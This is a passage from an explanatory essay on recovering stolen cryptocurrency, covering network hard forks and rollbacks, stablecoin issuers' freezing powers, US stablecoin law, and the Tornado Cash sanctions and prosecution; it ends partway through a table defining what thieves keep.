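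The list worked only if every block producer kept cooperating. CoinGape's *Polygon Proposes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49M Stolen POL* (2026) reports that an attacker offered a fee of about 219,450 POL, roughly $20,000, to get one transfer through, and reportedly offered validators cash as well. CryptoPotato's *Polygon Eyes Hard Fork to Recover 70.49 Million POL* explains that the list also did not cover every route a transfer could take, and that block producers' computers read it only at startup.

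Polygon's developers therefore proposed a hard fork, which they called an extreme measure that should not become common practice. According to EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026), the new software would reject anything signed with the thieves' keys and install a program at each address. Anyone could then trigger a transfer to recovery addresses fixed in advance. The developers planned to test the change on 3 December and aimed to apply it to the main network a week later.

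### Why nobody rolled Ethereum back for Bybit

On 21 February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion, mostly in ether, from the exchange Bybit. CryptoPotato's *Bybit Hack Fallout* (2025) reports that Arthur Hayes, a former exchange executive with large holdings of ether, called for a rollback. He argued that Ethereum had already given up its claim to be unchangeable in 2016, so it might as well roll back transactions again. Samson Mow, who runs a Bitcoin company, agreed, saying a rollback would stop North Korea spending the money on nuclear weapons. Mow also suggested adding a "zkflux capacitation layer", a meaningless term, so he may have been mocking Ethereum.

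Ethereum's developers did not write the software needed to carry out such a request, and Ethereum has no board that could have formally refused it. Tim Beiko, who coordinated the developers' meetings at the Ethereum Foundation, explained publicly why the 2016 fork was a poor precedent. The DAO's rules had trapped the stolen ether for a month, which left time to discuss, write and test a change. The Bybit thieves were able to move their ether immediately and did so, so a change aimed at one address would have missed most of it by the time the software was ready.

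A full rollback would have recovered the stolen ether wherever it had gone, but it would also have undone everyone else's transfers. If someone had sold 10 ether for $27,000 by bank transfer an hour after the theft, a rollback would have returned the ether to the seller without returning the $27,000 to the buyer, because the bank keeps a separate ledger. Someone who had redeemed stablecoins for dollars would have got the tokens back and kept the dollars, leaving the issuer with more tokens in circulation than it had money to back. Ethereum had relatively few such links to the outside economy in 2016 but a great many by 2025.

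### Whether networks should intervene

The argument for intervening is that when the thief's address is known and the money is still there, doing nothing lets the thief keep it. Green defended the Arbitrum freeze this way, paraphrasing the saying that evil triumphs when good people do nothing. Supporters also point out that the council's powers were public, so nobody using Arbitrum could claim to have been misled.

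Opponents think intervention destroys the main reason to use such a network, which is that nobody can take your coins without your key. A method that works on a thief would also work on a political dissident, or on someone a government has targeted by mistake. Robby Greenfield, who supported the Arbitrum freeze, pointed out on Arbitrum's forum that the council had shown it could impersonate any address and that nothing stopped it from doing so again for another purpose. Others there asked for published rules on when the council may act and whether the police can ask it to.

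Arbitrum's council already had the power to intervene, so refusing to help KelpDAO's victims would not have made anyone else's coins safer from the council. The opponents' better argument is that courts and governments are more likely to demand an intervention once they know one is possible. Binance's offer to cover the council members' legal costs suggests that this risk is taken seriously.

Even networks without a council may face such demands. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal held it arguable that Bitcoin's developers owed a duty to help an owner who had lost access to coins. The claimant was a company belonging to Craig Wright, who said he was Nakamoto. The company dropped the case in 2024 after another judge found that he was not, so whether developers owe such a duty remains an open question.

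### When an intervention can work

| Theft | Who intervened | Delay | Amount blocked or moved | Share of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | Most of Ethereum's miners | 33 days | 3.6 million ether | All, except on Ethereum Classic |
| Bybit, 2025 | Nobody on Ethereum | – | – | – |
| Cetus, 2025 | Sui's validators | Hours | $162 million | About 74% |
| KelpDAO, 2026 | Arbitrum's council | About two days | $71 million | About 24% |
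| Binance, 2026 | Arbitrum's council | About four hours | 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB | About 1% at most |

Small groups can act quickly. Arbitrum needed nine signatures, and Sui had little more than a hundred validators, many of whom were in regular contact. Ethereum has hundreds of thousands of validators, so if one ignores a thief's transfer, the next will include it. Even a small group may have reason not to act, however. A handful of businesses coordinate most of Bitcoin's mining and could probably arrange a call within an hour, but if they intervened, users might stop trusting the ledger, and the businesses' own coins and equipment could lose value.

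The stolen coins also have to stay where they are long enough to be recovered. The DAO case is misleading here because the fund's own rules held the coins in place. The KelpDAO thieves made a mistake by leaving $71 million at one address for two days. Once a thief has sold coins or pooled them with other people's, changing the ledger may take money from someone who did nothing wrong, and the validators have to decide whose claim is better, as a court would.

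Thieves can avoid the networks most likely to intervene. Of the roughly $6.36 billion that investigators traced in the Binance theft, UA.News' *Where Did Binance's $6.3 Billion Go* (2026) puts about $3.79 billion on Ethereum and $1.47 billion on Bitcoin. Arbitrum, Polygon and three other networks together held only about $80 million. Some of the money on Ethereum was in stablecoins, which their issuers could block, but nobody could readily take back the ether or the bitcoin. The KelpDAO thieves seem to have tried to avoid further intervention. After Arbitrum's council acted, the blockchain investigator ZachXBT reported that they had begun moving their remaining funds from Ethereum to Bitcoin.

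## Stablecoins and the issuer's power to freeze

A stablecoin's issuer can usually block a thief on its own if it acts before the thief exchanges the tokens for something else. Taking back a native coin requires a network's validators or council to cooperate.

### What the token's program allows

A stablecoin on Ethereum is a program that keeps its own ledger of addresses and balances. Circle, the American company that issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, can add a thief's address to a block list, which stops it from sending or receiving USDC. F-NEWS's *Nach dem Binance-Hack* points out that Circle can do this without the private key or the holder's device, so keeping USDC in a personal wallet doesn't protect it from a freeze.

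Tether's USDT, the largest stablecoin, has a similar list and a function that sets a blocked address's balance to zero. Suppose a thief holds 1 million stolen USDT. Tether can block the address, destroy the tokens and issue 1 million new ones to the victim. The number of tokens in circulation and the amount of money Tether needs to back them end up unchanged. This is a reversal rather than a reimbursement because the thief loses exactly what the victim regains.

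Circle's code on Ethereum, at least in versions used up to 2025, had no function for destroying someone else's tokens. Circle could get much the same result by permanently blocking a thief's tokens and issuing new ones to the victim. It can also replace the code with a version that gives it more powers.

A third method is a forced transfer. USD1, a stablecoin associated with the Trump family's company World Liberty Financial, has a function that moves tokens out of a blocked address without destroying or replacing them, according to Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves*. Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost* that the issuer, BitGo, used such controls to return the first portion of the money stolen from Binance in 2026.

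Some stablecoins, such as DAI, have none of these functions. DAI is meant to be worth a dollar, but a program issues it in return for deposits of other assets, and no company can block a DAI address.

### How long a freeze and a return take

An issuer's powers are tied to particular keys. Circle uses different keys to block addresses and to create tokens, so an employee with one key does not automatically have the other. Tether requires several keyholders to approve a freeze on Ethereum, which protects against a rogue employee but gives thieves a warning. The first approval appears on the public blockchain before the last one, so a thief who is watching can move the tokens in between. The analytics company AMLBot estimated in 2025 that about $78 million had escaped through such gaps since 2017, which is small compared with the billions Tether has frozen.

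After the last approval, Ethereum usually carries out the freeze within seconds. But each network has its own copy of the token's program and its own list of blocked addresses, so an issuer has to block a thief separately on each one. Most of the delay usually comes earlier, while the victim notices the theft, works out which addresses the thief is using and persuades the issuer to act.

Returning the money takes longer because the issuer has to decide who owns it. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told The Block that issuers want "a clear legal basis" before they reissue tokens, such as a court order confirming the owner (*Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order from Abu Dhabi court*, 2026). He estimated that this could take weeks or months. Meanwhile the issuer keeps the dollars that back the frozen tokens and can earn interest on them, so it has little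 financial reason to hurry.

Victims may not get everything back either. CoinGape's *Tether Sought 20% Fee to Reissue Funds for Some Hack Victims* relays a Bloomberg report that Tether quoted some victims fees of up to 20%. Tether's published policy, which covers tokens that people sent to the wrong place by mistake, sets a fee of up to 10% or $1,000, whichever is greater. Nobody has reported that a theft victim accepted the higher fee.

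### Tether's freezes

Tether, which is based in El Salvador, freezes tokens at the request of police forces and on its own judgement. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company's blog, describes Tether's approach as freezing first and dealing with the legal details later. Tether also blocks addresses on the sanctions list of the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC).

Tether said in 2025 that it had frozen over $2.9 billion in total. By April 2026 the total was $4.4 billion, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). Tether says it froze more than $1.5 billion from the Binance theft within 30 minutes, and it afterwards claimed a total of over $7 billion. The Paypers reports that Tether also claims to have returned about $1.2 billion to owners and law enforcement by reissuing tokens.

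These figures come from Tether, but anyone can check much of the freezing on public blockchains. *StableAML*, a 2026 paper by Juvinski, Li and Brini of Duke University, cites an independent estimate of over $4 billion in frozen USDT and more than $1 billion in frozen USDC. The estimate comes from a 2025 paper by Griffin and colleagues. Returns to victims are harder to check, because a new token sent to an address does not show that the address belongs to a victim.

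If Tether's claims are right, it has returned roughly 17% of what it has frozen. This understates how well the process works for victims, since the frozen total includes the recent Binance money and tokens that Tether would not return to the sanctioned organisations that owned them. Without the Binance money and this year's Iranian freezes, the share is about a quarter.

The largest Iran-linked freeze was in April 2026, when Tether blocked more than $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from OFAC and US law enforcement. The next day, OFAC identified the addresses as belonging to Iran's central bank. In July, Tether froze another $130 million in four wallets as the Treasury extended its sanctions. The company puts its Iran-linked freezes for the year at nearly $550 million.

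The order of events in April probably mattered, because if OFAC had published the addresses first, whoever controlled them could have exchanged the USDT for ether within minutes. But that order also meant that Tether froze a central bank's money before the public designation that identified it. A central bank presumably holds stablecoins as a substitute for dollars in a bank account and, unlike a hacker, is in no hurry to launder them, so there is a good chance they will still be there when the issuer acts.

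Criminals still use USDT despite Tether's readiness to freeze it. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, found that the Cambodian conglomerate Huione moved at least $1.4 billion in USDT, some of it after the United States had named Huione a money-laundering organisation.

### The dispute over Drift

On 1 April 2026 hackers took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network. They had gained the trust of people at Drift and then deeper access to its systems. Fortune (2026) reports that they converted the stolen cryptocurrencies to USDC and then moved the USDC off Solana. Investigators later blamed North Korea.

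The hackers moved USDC to Ethereum through Circle's own transfer service, which destroys USDC on one network and creates the same amount on another after Circle's computers confirm that the first tokens are gone. The blockchain investigator ZachXBT complained that Circle was "asleep" while the hackers moved tens of millions of dollars this way during US business hours. Unchained also quotes a security researcher who found that the hackers had held USDC in several wallets for one to three hours before converting it.

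Other, smaller companies acted faster. DL News (2026) reports that they froze some of the more than $295 million stolen, and that the hackers got away with $230 million. A former Drift trader has brought a class action alleging that Circle did nothing while the hackers disposed of the money.

Critics also pointed to earlier cases. Di Salvo reports in *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime* that ZachXBT published 15 examples of what he considered minimal action by Circle. Gizmodo puts the combined losses since 2022 at more than $420 million. This is a critic's count, and a faster freeze would not necessarily have saved all the money.

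Circle replied in *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) that it freezes USDC only when an appropriate authority legally compels it, and that this rule protects every holder from arbitrary or political interference. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that freezing at a private company's discretion would create a "moral quandary". Lorenzo Valente of the investment firm ARK Invest asked why Circle should freeze the Drift hacker's funds but not a suspicious wallet in Nigeria, although he accepted that the stolen money would probably help pay for North Korean weapons. The Defiant presents his argument alongside the case against Circle.

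Circle is right that many accusations of theft are hard to judge. The complaint and list of transfers that a stablecoin issuer sees may stem from a robbery, a failed business deal or a quarrel between former partners. But Drift was an easier case. The platform could identify the addresses that had emptied it, the sums were enormous, and blocking those addresses for a day or two would have done fairly little harm to an innocent holder. Circle could have lifted the freeze if it turned out to be a mistake, but nobody could recall the USDC after the hackers had sold it.

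Circle has a credible legal reason not to freeze money without an order. A holder could sue it for doing so, while victims have had little success so far in making issuers pay for failing to act. Circle has therefore asked for a safe harbour, a law protecting issuers that act quickly against suspected thefts. *Circle CEO Defends Much-Critiqued Response to Drift Hack* (Inabinet, 2026) reports that Allaire, the CEO, repeated the company's policy at a conference in Seoul, and it describes the request as a liability carve-out.

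It is unclear how strictly Circle has applied its own rule. Allaire said that an instruction from law enforcement or a court would be enough, but New York prosecutors complained to US senators in January 2026 that Circle had refused police requests made without a court order. Yet Circle froze about $1.1 billion after the Binance theft in coordination with law enforcement. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reported the freeze the next day, and Binance did not get its Abu Dhabi court order until almost three weeks later. Circle can evidently act within hours when the authorities are involved early enough, so part of the problem in the Drift case may have been how long it took to involve them.

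### What US law requires

The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, is the first US federal law written for stablecoins. It takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. To operate under the Act, an issuer must have the technical ability to obey lawful orders to seize, freeze or destroy tokens or prevent their transfer, and it must obey those orders. Each order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review by a court or agency.

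The Act also requires issuers to follow the laws against money laundering and sanctions evasion that apply to other financial institutions. US exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's tokens unless the issuer is able to comply with lawful orders and does so. In 2026 the Treasury proposed rules that would require issuers to run sanctions compliance programmes with internal controls, testing and audits. The public had until 9 June to comment, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026).

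A stablecoin that nobody can freeze is therefore unlikely to qualify under the Act. But the Act does not require an issuer to freeze tokens just because a victim has reported a theft. Someone still has to obtain an order, and the hackers in the Drift case needed only a few hours.

### Swapping before the freeze

A thief can avoid a freeze by the issuer by exchanging stablecoins for a native coin such as ether. On a decentralised exchange, a program that holds a pool of both, this can take less than a minute and requires nobody's permission. The stolen USDC ends up in the pool, which belongs to its depositors. If Circle then blocked the pool's address, it would hurt those depositors while the thief kept the ether. The National's *Binance receives Abu Dhabi court order to 'freeze' assets after $6.3bn heist* (2026) reports that the FBI observed the Binance thieves converting stolen assets into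 ether.

A study of a common fraud called address poisoning measures how often this happens. The scammer creates an address whose first and last characters match those of an address the victim has paid before, then makes it appear in the victim's transaction history. Many wallets show only those characters, so a victim who copies an address from the history may send the next payment to the scammer.

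*The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 56 million poisoning attempts and 4,209 payments by victims in Ethereum's records from November 2022 to May 2025. It traces the 1,832 payments of at least $1,000 through up to 15 further transfers. The table shows what the victims sent.

| Asset | Payments | Value when sent |
|---|---|---|
| USDT | 1,012 | $61.6 million |
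| USDC | 394 | $20.1 million |
| DAI | 28 | $2.0 million |
| Ether | 327 | $12.2 million |
| Wrapped bitcoin (a token backed by bitcoin) | 4 | $68.5 million |
| Other tokens | 67 | $1.4 million |
| Total | 1,832 | $165.8 million |

Stablecoins made up 78% of the payments but only about half of the value, because one victim sent $68.46 million in wrapped bitcoin. Without that payment, stablecoins made up about 86% of the value.

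The mix of assets was very different by the time the money reached a mixer, an exchange or another public service. Of the $56.2 million that Dau and colleagues traced that far, $47.7 million was ether and $4.8 million was wrapped ether, a token that represents ether. Together they made up 93% of the total.

This pattern is consistent with thieves selling stablecoins to escape a freeze, but doesn't prove that this was their reason. About two-thirds of the traced money went to Tornado Cash, a mixer whose users deposit mostly ether, so the scammers would have needed ether whether or not they feared a freeze by Tether. The researchers also traced only about a third of the losses to a service. Some of the rest may still have been in the scammers' wallets or more than 15 transfers away.

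The study also includes a case in which the issuer was quick enough. In 2023 Tether froze 20 million USDT that a victim had sent to a scammer, nearly a third of all the USDT in the table. But most of the scammers stole sums too small to attract that kind of attention.

A scam address that has received only USDT cannot normally send it on, because Ethereum charges its fees in ether. Dau and colleagues found 944 addresses that had supplied ether to successful scam addresses to cover these fees. In one case, a payment of 0.0277 ether allowed a scammer to forward 300,000 USDT. The need for ether gives an issuer little extra time to freeze the USDT, because the scammer can automate the ether payment.

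Juvinski and colleagues note that criminals respond to freezes by passing money through extra addresses and services, which makes it harder to follow. Thieves who sell into ether risk a sharp fall in its price while they look for a buyer. DAI avoids that risk, but a thief with hundreds of millions of dollars would have trouble buying enough of it at once without pushing up the price.

### Mistaken freezes and stolen powers

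When an issuer freezes an address, it blocks all the money there, including money unrelated to the theft. If a shop holds 100,000 USDC and a thief spends 500 stolen USDC there, a freeze on the shop's address stops all 100,500. Daodu writes that some of the wallets issuers blocked after the Binance theft did not belong to the hackers. BlockEden.xyz reports that Circle froze 16 wallets in March 2026 because of a sealed civil case and later released five of them. If that is right, Circle's insistence on legal process did not prevent mistakes, and the secrecy of the case would have made it harder for the owners to learn why their money was frozen.

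Freezing on automatic alerts alone would probably be much worse. Juvinski and colleagues cite research that found more than 95% of alerts from conventional bank monitoring systems were false. A bank employee can dismiss a false alert before the customer notices, but if an issuer froze first and checked later, every false alert would freeze someone's money.

These problems support short freezes and quick appeals more than they support requiring a court order for every freeze. An innocent holder who loses access for 48 hours may miss a payment, but a theft victim may lose everything if the issuer waits. The balance changes if freezes last for months, as they can when nobody has decided who owns the money.

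The keys that control an issuer's powers are also a target. There seems to be no public case of an intruder taking over a major issuer's power to block addresses, but one who did could unblock stolen tokens, freeze the savings of millions of people or, with the right key, create unlimited new tokens. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron network, warned in April 2026 that World Liberty could freeze or destroy holders' USD1 at any time, according to CryptoPotato's *WLFI Returns 27.8M Frozen USD1 to Binance From Hacker Wallet*. Sun has a grievance because the company blocked one of his addresses the year before, but anyone who obtained its keys could also freeze or destroy USD1.

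An intruder who created new tokens would make less money than their face value suggests. In October 2025 Paxos, the issuer of PayPal's stablecoin, accidentally created about $300 trillion of it and destroyed it about 20 minutes later. Like Bithumb's nonexistent bitcoin, the tokens were worth only what others would give for them before the mistake became known. An intruder might quickly sell some for ether, but the issuer could refuse to redeem the rest and start a new version of the token using the balances from before the attack.

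An easier attack might be to deceive the issuer. In 2021 hackers posing as police officers obtained customer data from Apple and Meta. A forged request could also persuade an issuer to freeze a rival's money or reissue it to the wrong person, and an issuer that acts within minutes has less time to check who is asking. Reissuing tokens is more dangerous than freezing them, because a wrongly frozen balance is still there when the issuer discovers the fraud, while a criminal who receives new tokens can immediately swap them for ether.

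## Sanctions against cryptocurrency mixers

A thief who has swapped stolen stablecoins for ether no longer has to worry about the stablecoins' issuer. But anyone can still follow the ether across the public ledger, and an exchange that recognises it may refuse it. A mixer hides the link between the stolen coins and the coins the thief later tries to spend. In August 2022 the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, one of the most popular mixers, to try to stop people using it.

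### How a mixer hides where coins came from

A mixer collects equal deposits from many people in one pool and later pays the same amounts out to new addresses. The blockchain shows every deposit and withdrawal, but not which deposit matches which withdrawal. If 100 people each deposit one ether and one ether is then withdrawn, an observer with no other information has a 1 in 100 chance of guessing whose it was. *The Dark Art of Financial Disguise in Web3* (Sarkhosh, Maroof and Barradas, 2025) calls the group that a user hides in the "anonymity set".

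In older mixers, an operator held the coins and could steal them or hand customer records to the police. In Tornado Cash, a program on the blockchain holds the coins instead. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) explains that users withdraw with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that they know the secret attached to one of the deposits without revealing which one.

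The protection a mixer gives a thief depends on how much of the pool belongs to other people. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 deposits of 100 ether each. A thief who made one of them has 999 others to hide among. If the thief made 900 of them, an investigator who assumes that any withdrawal is stolen will be right nine times out of ten, and an exchange might reasonably refuse everything that comes out of the pool.

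Mixers are better at hiding small thefts than large ones. Cristodaro and colleagues report that Tornado Cash's Ethereum pools held more than 200,000 ether before the sanctions. The Bybit thieves took about twice that.

### Whom the sanctions bound

On 8 August 2022 OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, added Tornado Cash to its list of blocked persons. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a New York Fed study, quotes OFAC's claim that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. That was close to the total that had ever passed through it. The tracing company Elliptic estimated at the time that at least $1.5 billion, about a fifth, came from crime. Some of that money was North Korea's. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, notes that the hackers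 who stole more than $600 million from the Ronin network early in 2022 sent stolen tokens to Tornado Cash.

The sanctions prohibited "all transactions by U.S. persons or within the United States" involving Tornado Cash's assets. Because Tornado Cash was a program that nobody could switch off, the sanctions could only affect the people and companies around it.

| Who | Did the sanctions bind them? | What they did |
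|---|---|---|
| US exchanges and stablecoin issuers | Yes | Circle blocked the USDC in the mixer's pools |
| Wallets and websites that give access to the program | If they had US ties | Major wallets removed access or displayed warnings |
| Companies that pass users' transactions to the network | If they had US ties | Some refused to pass on Tornado Cash transactions |
| Miners, and later validators | If they had US ties | Some left the transactions out, others included them |
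| The program | No | It kept running |

Ethermine had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other group of miners. It stopped processing them after the sanctions were announced, according to *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022). Ethereum replaced its miners with validators the following month. Most validators now accept ready-made blocks from specialist companies called builders, which pay to have their blocks chosen, so either group can keep a transaction out of a block.

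The two largest validators, which together accounted for about 40% of blocks, kept accepting blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. Liberty Street Economics found that these blocks paid 15 to 23% less in fees than others, which suggests that the validators acted on principle. From August 2023, one company, Titan Builder, supplied nearly all the Tornado Cash blocks they accepted.

A few willing participants are enough to get Tornado Cash transactions onto Ethereum, which adds a block about every 12 seconds. If 90% of blocks excluded these transactions, each would wait ten blocks on average, or about two minutes. The research that Brownworth and colleagues cite found actual delays of a few seconds.

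### What happened to deposits

The sanctions came as a surprise, so researchers could compare the use of Tornado Cash before and after the announcement. Brownworth and colleagues did this for Ethereum and found that the number of transactions fell by about 72% and stayed low. However, the amount of money in the pools recovered and rose above its earlier level in every pool except the one for the largest deposits. They concluded that Tornado Cash still worked as a privacy tool.

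Cristodaro and colleagues collected every deposit to and withdrawal from the mixer on Ethereum and two other networks up to June 2025, and found that activity fell by more than 90% on all three within a month of the sanctions. On Ethereum, the mixer had averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, and weekly transactions later settled in the low hundreds. Large depositors left first. According to the paper, the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months, and balances were still falling after the United States lifted the sanctions.

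The claim about balances is doubtful. The paper also lists the total number of deposits and withdrawals for each pool, and the difference implies that about 148,000 ether remained on Ethereum in June 2025. A two-thirds fall from somewhat over 200,000, followed by a further decline, would have left far less. The pools probably held more than the paper suggests, though they were used far less than before. A thief who makes hundreds of withdrawals in a week is easier to notice in a quiet pool.

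In both studies, the effect of the sanctions is hard to separate from the effects of other events in cryptocurrency in 2022, when prices collapsed. Cristodaro and colleagues acknowledge that they had no similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison.

It is also unclear who left, because a blockchain records addresses but doesn't show which ones belong to thieves. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* reports that 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth $62.6 million, in roughly the first eight weeks after the announcement, and that only 75 of them had used the mixer before. The rest could have belonged to new users or to old users with new addresses.

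Many criminals appear to have kept using Tornado Cash despite the sanctions. The address-poisoning scammers of 2022 to 2025 sent about two-thirds of their traceable money to it, mostly while it was under sanctions. Thieves still use it. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) describes a hacker who waited two months before starting to move tens of millions of dollars through the mixer.

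The sanctions may therefore have reduced the number of criminal deposits into Tornado Cash while increasing their share of the total. Suppose 20 of every 100 deposits were criminal before the sanctions, and 10 of every 28 were criminal afterward. The number of criminal deposits would have halved, but their share would have risen from 20% to 36%. A higher share would have been bad for the thieves, since exchanges have less reason to accept coins from a pool that mostly contains stolen ones.

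### The appeals court ruling and the end of the sanctions

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury a month after the announcement. A federal judge in Texas ruled against them in August 2023. Brownworth and colleagues found that some large builders then started excluding Tornado Cash transactions, apparently having waited to see whether the sanctions were lawful.

On 26 November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit reversed the decision. The sanctions were based on a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The judges held that something is property only if somebody can own it, and that nobody could own the programs behind Tornado Cash's pools. The developers had permanently given up the power to change them in 2020, so no one could stop anyone else from using them. This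 reasoning resembles the Law Commission's description of control as the ability to exclude others.

Basis Desk's *Smart Contracts, Privacy Tools and Sanctions Law Explained* (2026) points out that the ruling covers programs without "admin keys", which would let somebody alter them. It doesn't protect a mixer whose developers can still change it, or a company that runs one. The judges accepted that North Korean laundering was a real problem for the Treasury, but said it was up to Congress to update the law.

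The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The following month the Texas court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

### The prosecution of Roman Storm

Governments can prosecute the people who build or run a mixer. The simplest cases involve an operator who took in customers' coins. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixer Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

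Prosecutors in New York charged Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, with conspiring to launder money, to evade sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. Storm never held his users' coins, but prosecutors said he had knowingly helped criminals hide more than $1 billion. In August 2025, a jury convicted him on the licensing charge and could not agree on the other two.

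In March 2026, prosecutors asked to retry Roman Storm on both of those charges and proposed a date between 5 and 12 October, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. She heard both sides in April but did not rule that day.

Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet* gives the defence's position that Storm wrote open-source software and had no control over how others used it. His lawyers say that convicting him would make it a crime to publish code, which the First Amendment protects as speech. The prosecutors reply that he also kept maintaining a service he knew criminals were using, and made money from it.

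The Fifth Circuit's ruling doesn't settle this. Storm could not alter the pools, but he and his colleagues could alter the website most people used to reach them. If the prosecutors are right, a developer who wants to avoid liability should publish the program and then have no further involvement, which would leave nobody to screen out thieves. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* reports that one prosecutor at the April hearing seemed to suggest that anyone whose money mixed with criminals' money might be liable too.

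The US government has been inconsistent about mixers. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. In May 2024, a Dutch court had convicted another of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. He appealed.

### Whether swap services could refuse

Thieves with too much ether for a mixer can exchange it for bitcoin through a cross-chain swap service. The best known is THORChain, a network of roughly 100 operators who jointly hold pools of bitcoin, ether and other coins. A customer sends ether to an address the operators control, and the operators send bitcoin from the pool to an address the customer chooses. Customers don't have to identify themselves. The Bybit thieves used THORChain heavily in 2025.

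A swap hides much less than a mixer because both halves appear on public blockchains, and investigators can often match them. *Tracing the Shadows* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic tracing program on 82 real laundering cases. In the 19 cases where money crossed between blockchains, the program found 95.8% of the addresses involved, almost as high a share as in the cases that stayed on one blockchain. But it stops tracing money that enters a mixer.

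Thieves use swaps to get bitcoin without going through a company that checks identities. Sarkhosh and colleagues note that when a company carries out the swap, the records connecting the two halves are in its own databases. The police can demand those records or shut the company down. German police shut down the swap service eXch in 2025 and seized about €34 million in cryptocurrency. eXch had refused Bybit's request to block the stolen funds.

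THORChain's operators can block payments, which undermines its defenders' claim that, like Tornado Cash's program, it is neutral infrastructure that nobody controls. A payment out of a THORChain pool needs signatures from about two-thirds of the operators responsible for it, so a little over a third can block the payment by not signing. Operators halted the network after hackers attacked it in 2021, and in January 2025 they suspended its savings and lending services because it could not pay its debts.

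After the Bybit theft, a few operators halted trading in ether, but others soon restarted it, and one of the project's main developers resigned. By then the FBI had published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked such services to block them. The operators could evidently have refused to process trades, at least for addresses on the list, but most chose not to refuse, while the network earned millions of dollars in fees.

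Refusing the thieves would still have been harder for THORChain's operators than for an exchange. The thieves kept moving the ether to new addresses, so any list was soon out of date, and halting all ether trading would have shut out honest customers. Some operators also feared that if they blocked one group of users, governments would expect them to block others. These are serious reasons not to censor users, but they don't mean the operators were unable to do so. A US court that followed the Fifth Circuit's reasoning would probably draw the same distinction, since the operators can exclude people from their pools.

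### The case for sanctions and the civil-liberties case against them

Sanctions make a mixer less useful to thieves even though its program keeps running. When lawful users leave, thieves have fewer transactions to hide among, and when exchanges refuse mixed coins, those coins are harder to spend. Thieves can move elsewhere, as the Bybit thieves did. If they move to swap services, whose transactions investigators can follow, the police are still better off than before. The benefit is less clear if they move to an unsanctioned mixer.

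Sanctions on mixers harm people who have done nothing wrong. If an employer pays someone in ether on a public blockchain, anyone who knows that person's address can see their balance and transactions. A mixer lets them buy a coffee without showing the café their savings. Others use mixers to donate to a cause without attracting attention. Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin said he had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine. Asianet Newsable reports that the Treasury told Congress in March 2026 that mixers can serve legitimate financial privacy purposes.

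The 2022 sanctions were also clumsy. Americans who already had money in the pools could not lawfully withdraw it without a licence. A prankster sent small amounts of ether from Tornado Cash to celebrities' public addresses. The celebrities could not decline the transfers, which technically put them in contact with a sanctioned entity. OFAC then invited people to apply for licences to withdraw their deposits and said it would not prioritise pursuing unwanted gifts. This dealt with the oddest results, but people had to identify themselves to the government to get their money out of a privacy tool.

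Supporters of sanctions can fairly say that lawful users helped hide North Korea's transactions, whether they meant to or not. Opponents answer that anyone who uses cash or encrypted messages also helps criminals hide, and that governments usually pursue the criminals and leave the tool alone. The analogy is imperfect because each deposit in a mixer directly helps to hide the others, whereas a banknote doesn't become harder to trace when more people use banknotes in the same week.

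As a compromise, mixers could turn thieves away themselves. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that mixers could work with tracing companies to reject deposits from flagged addresses. A newer design called Privacy Pools lets users prove that a withdrawal came from one of a set of approved deposits without revealing which one. A thief whose deposit is left out of that set can still withdraw the money, but only by revealing where it came from. However, someone has to decide which deposits to approve before a thief's coins have mixed with everyone else's.

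## How much thieves kept in the largest cryptocurrency thefts

Mixers and swap services help thieves keep stolen coins, while freezes and court orders take them away. The largest thefts give some idea of which has mattered more, but published figures often don't separate money that was frozen, money the victim recovered and money the victim replaced from its own funds.

### What counts as kept

The kept share of a theft is the part the thief has spent or can still spend. Separating five things that can happen to stolen cryptocurrency makes this share easier to work out.

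| Term | What has happened | Can the thief spend it? | Does the victim have it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | A company or network has blocked it | Not while the block lasts | No |
| Returned | The victim controls it again | No | Yes |
| Still held | It is at addresses the thief controls | Yes, if someone will accept it | No |
| Laundered | The thief has swapped or mixed it to hide its source | Yes, and more easily | No |
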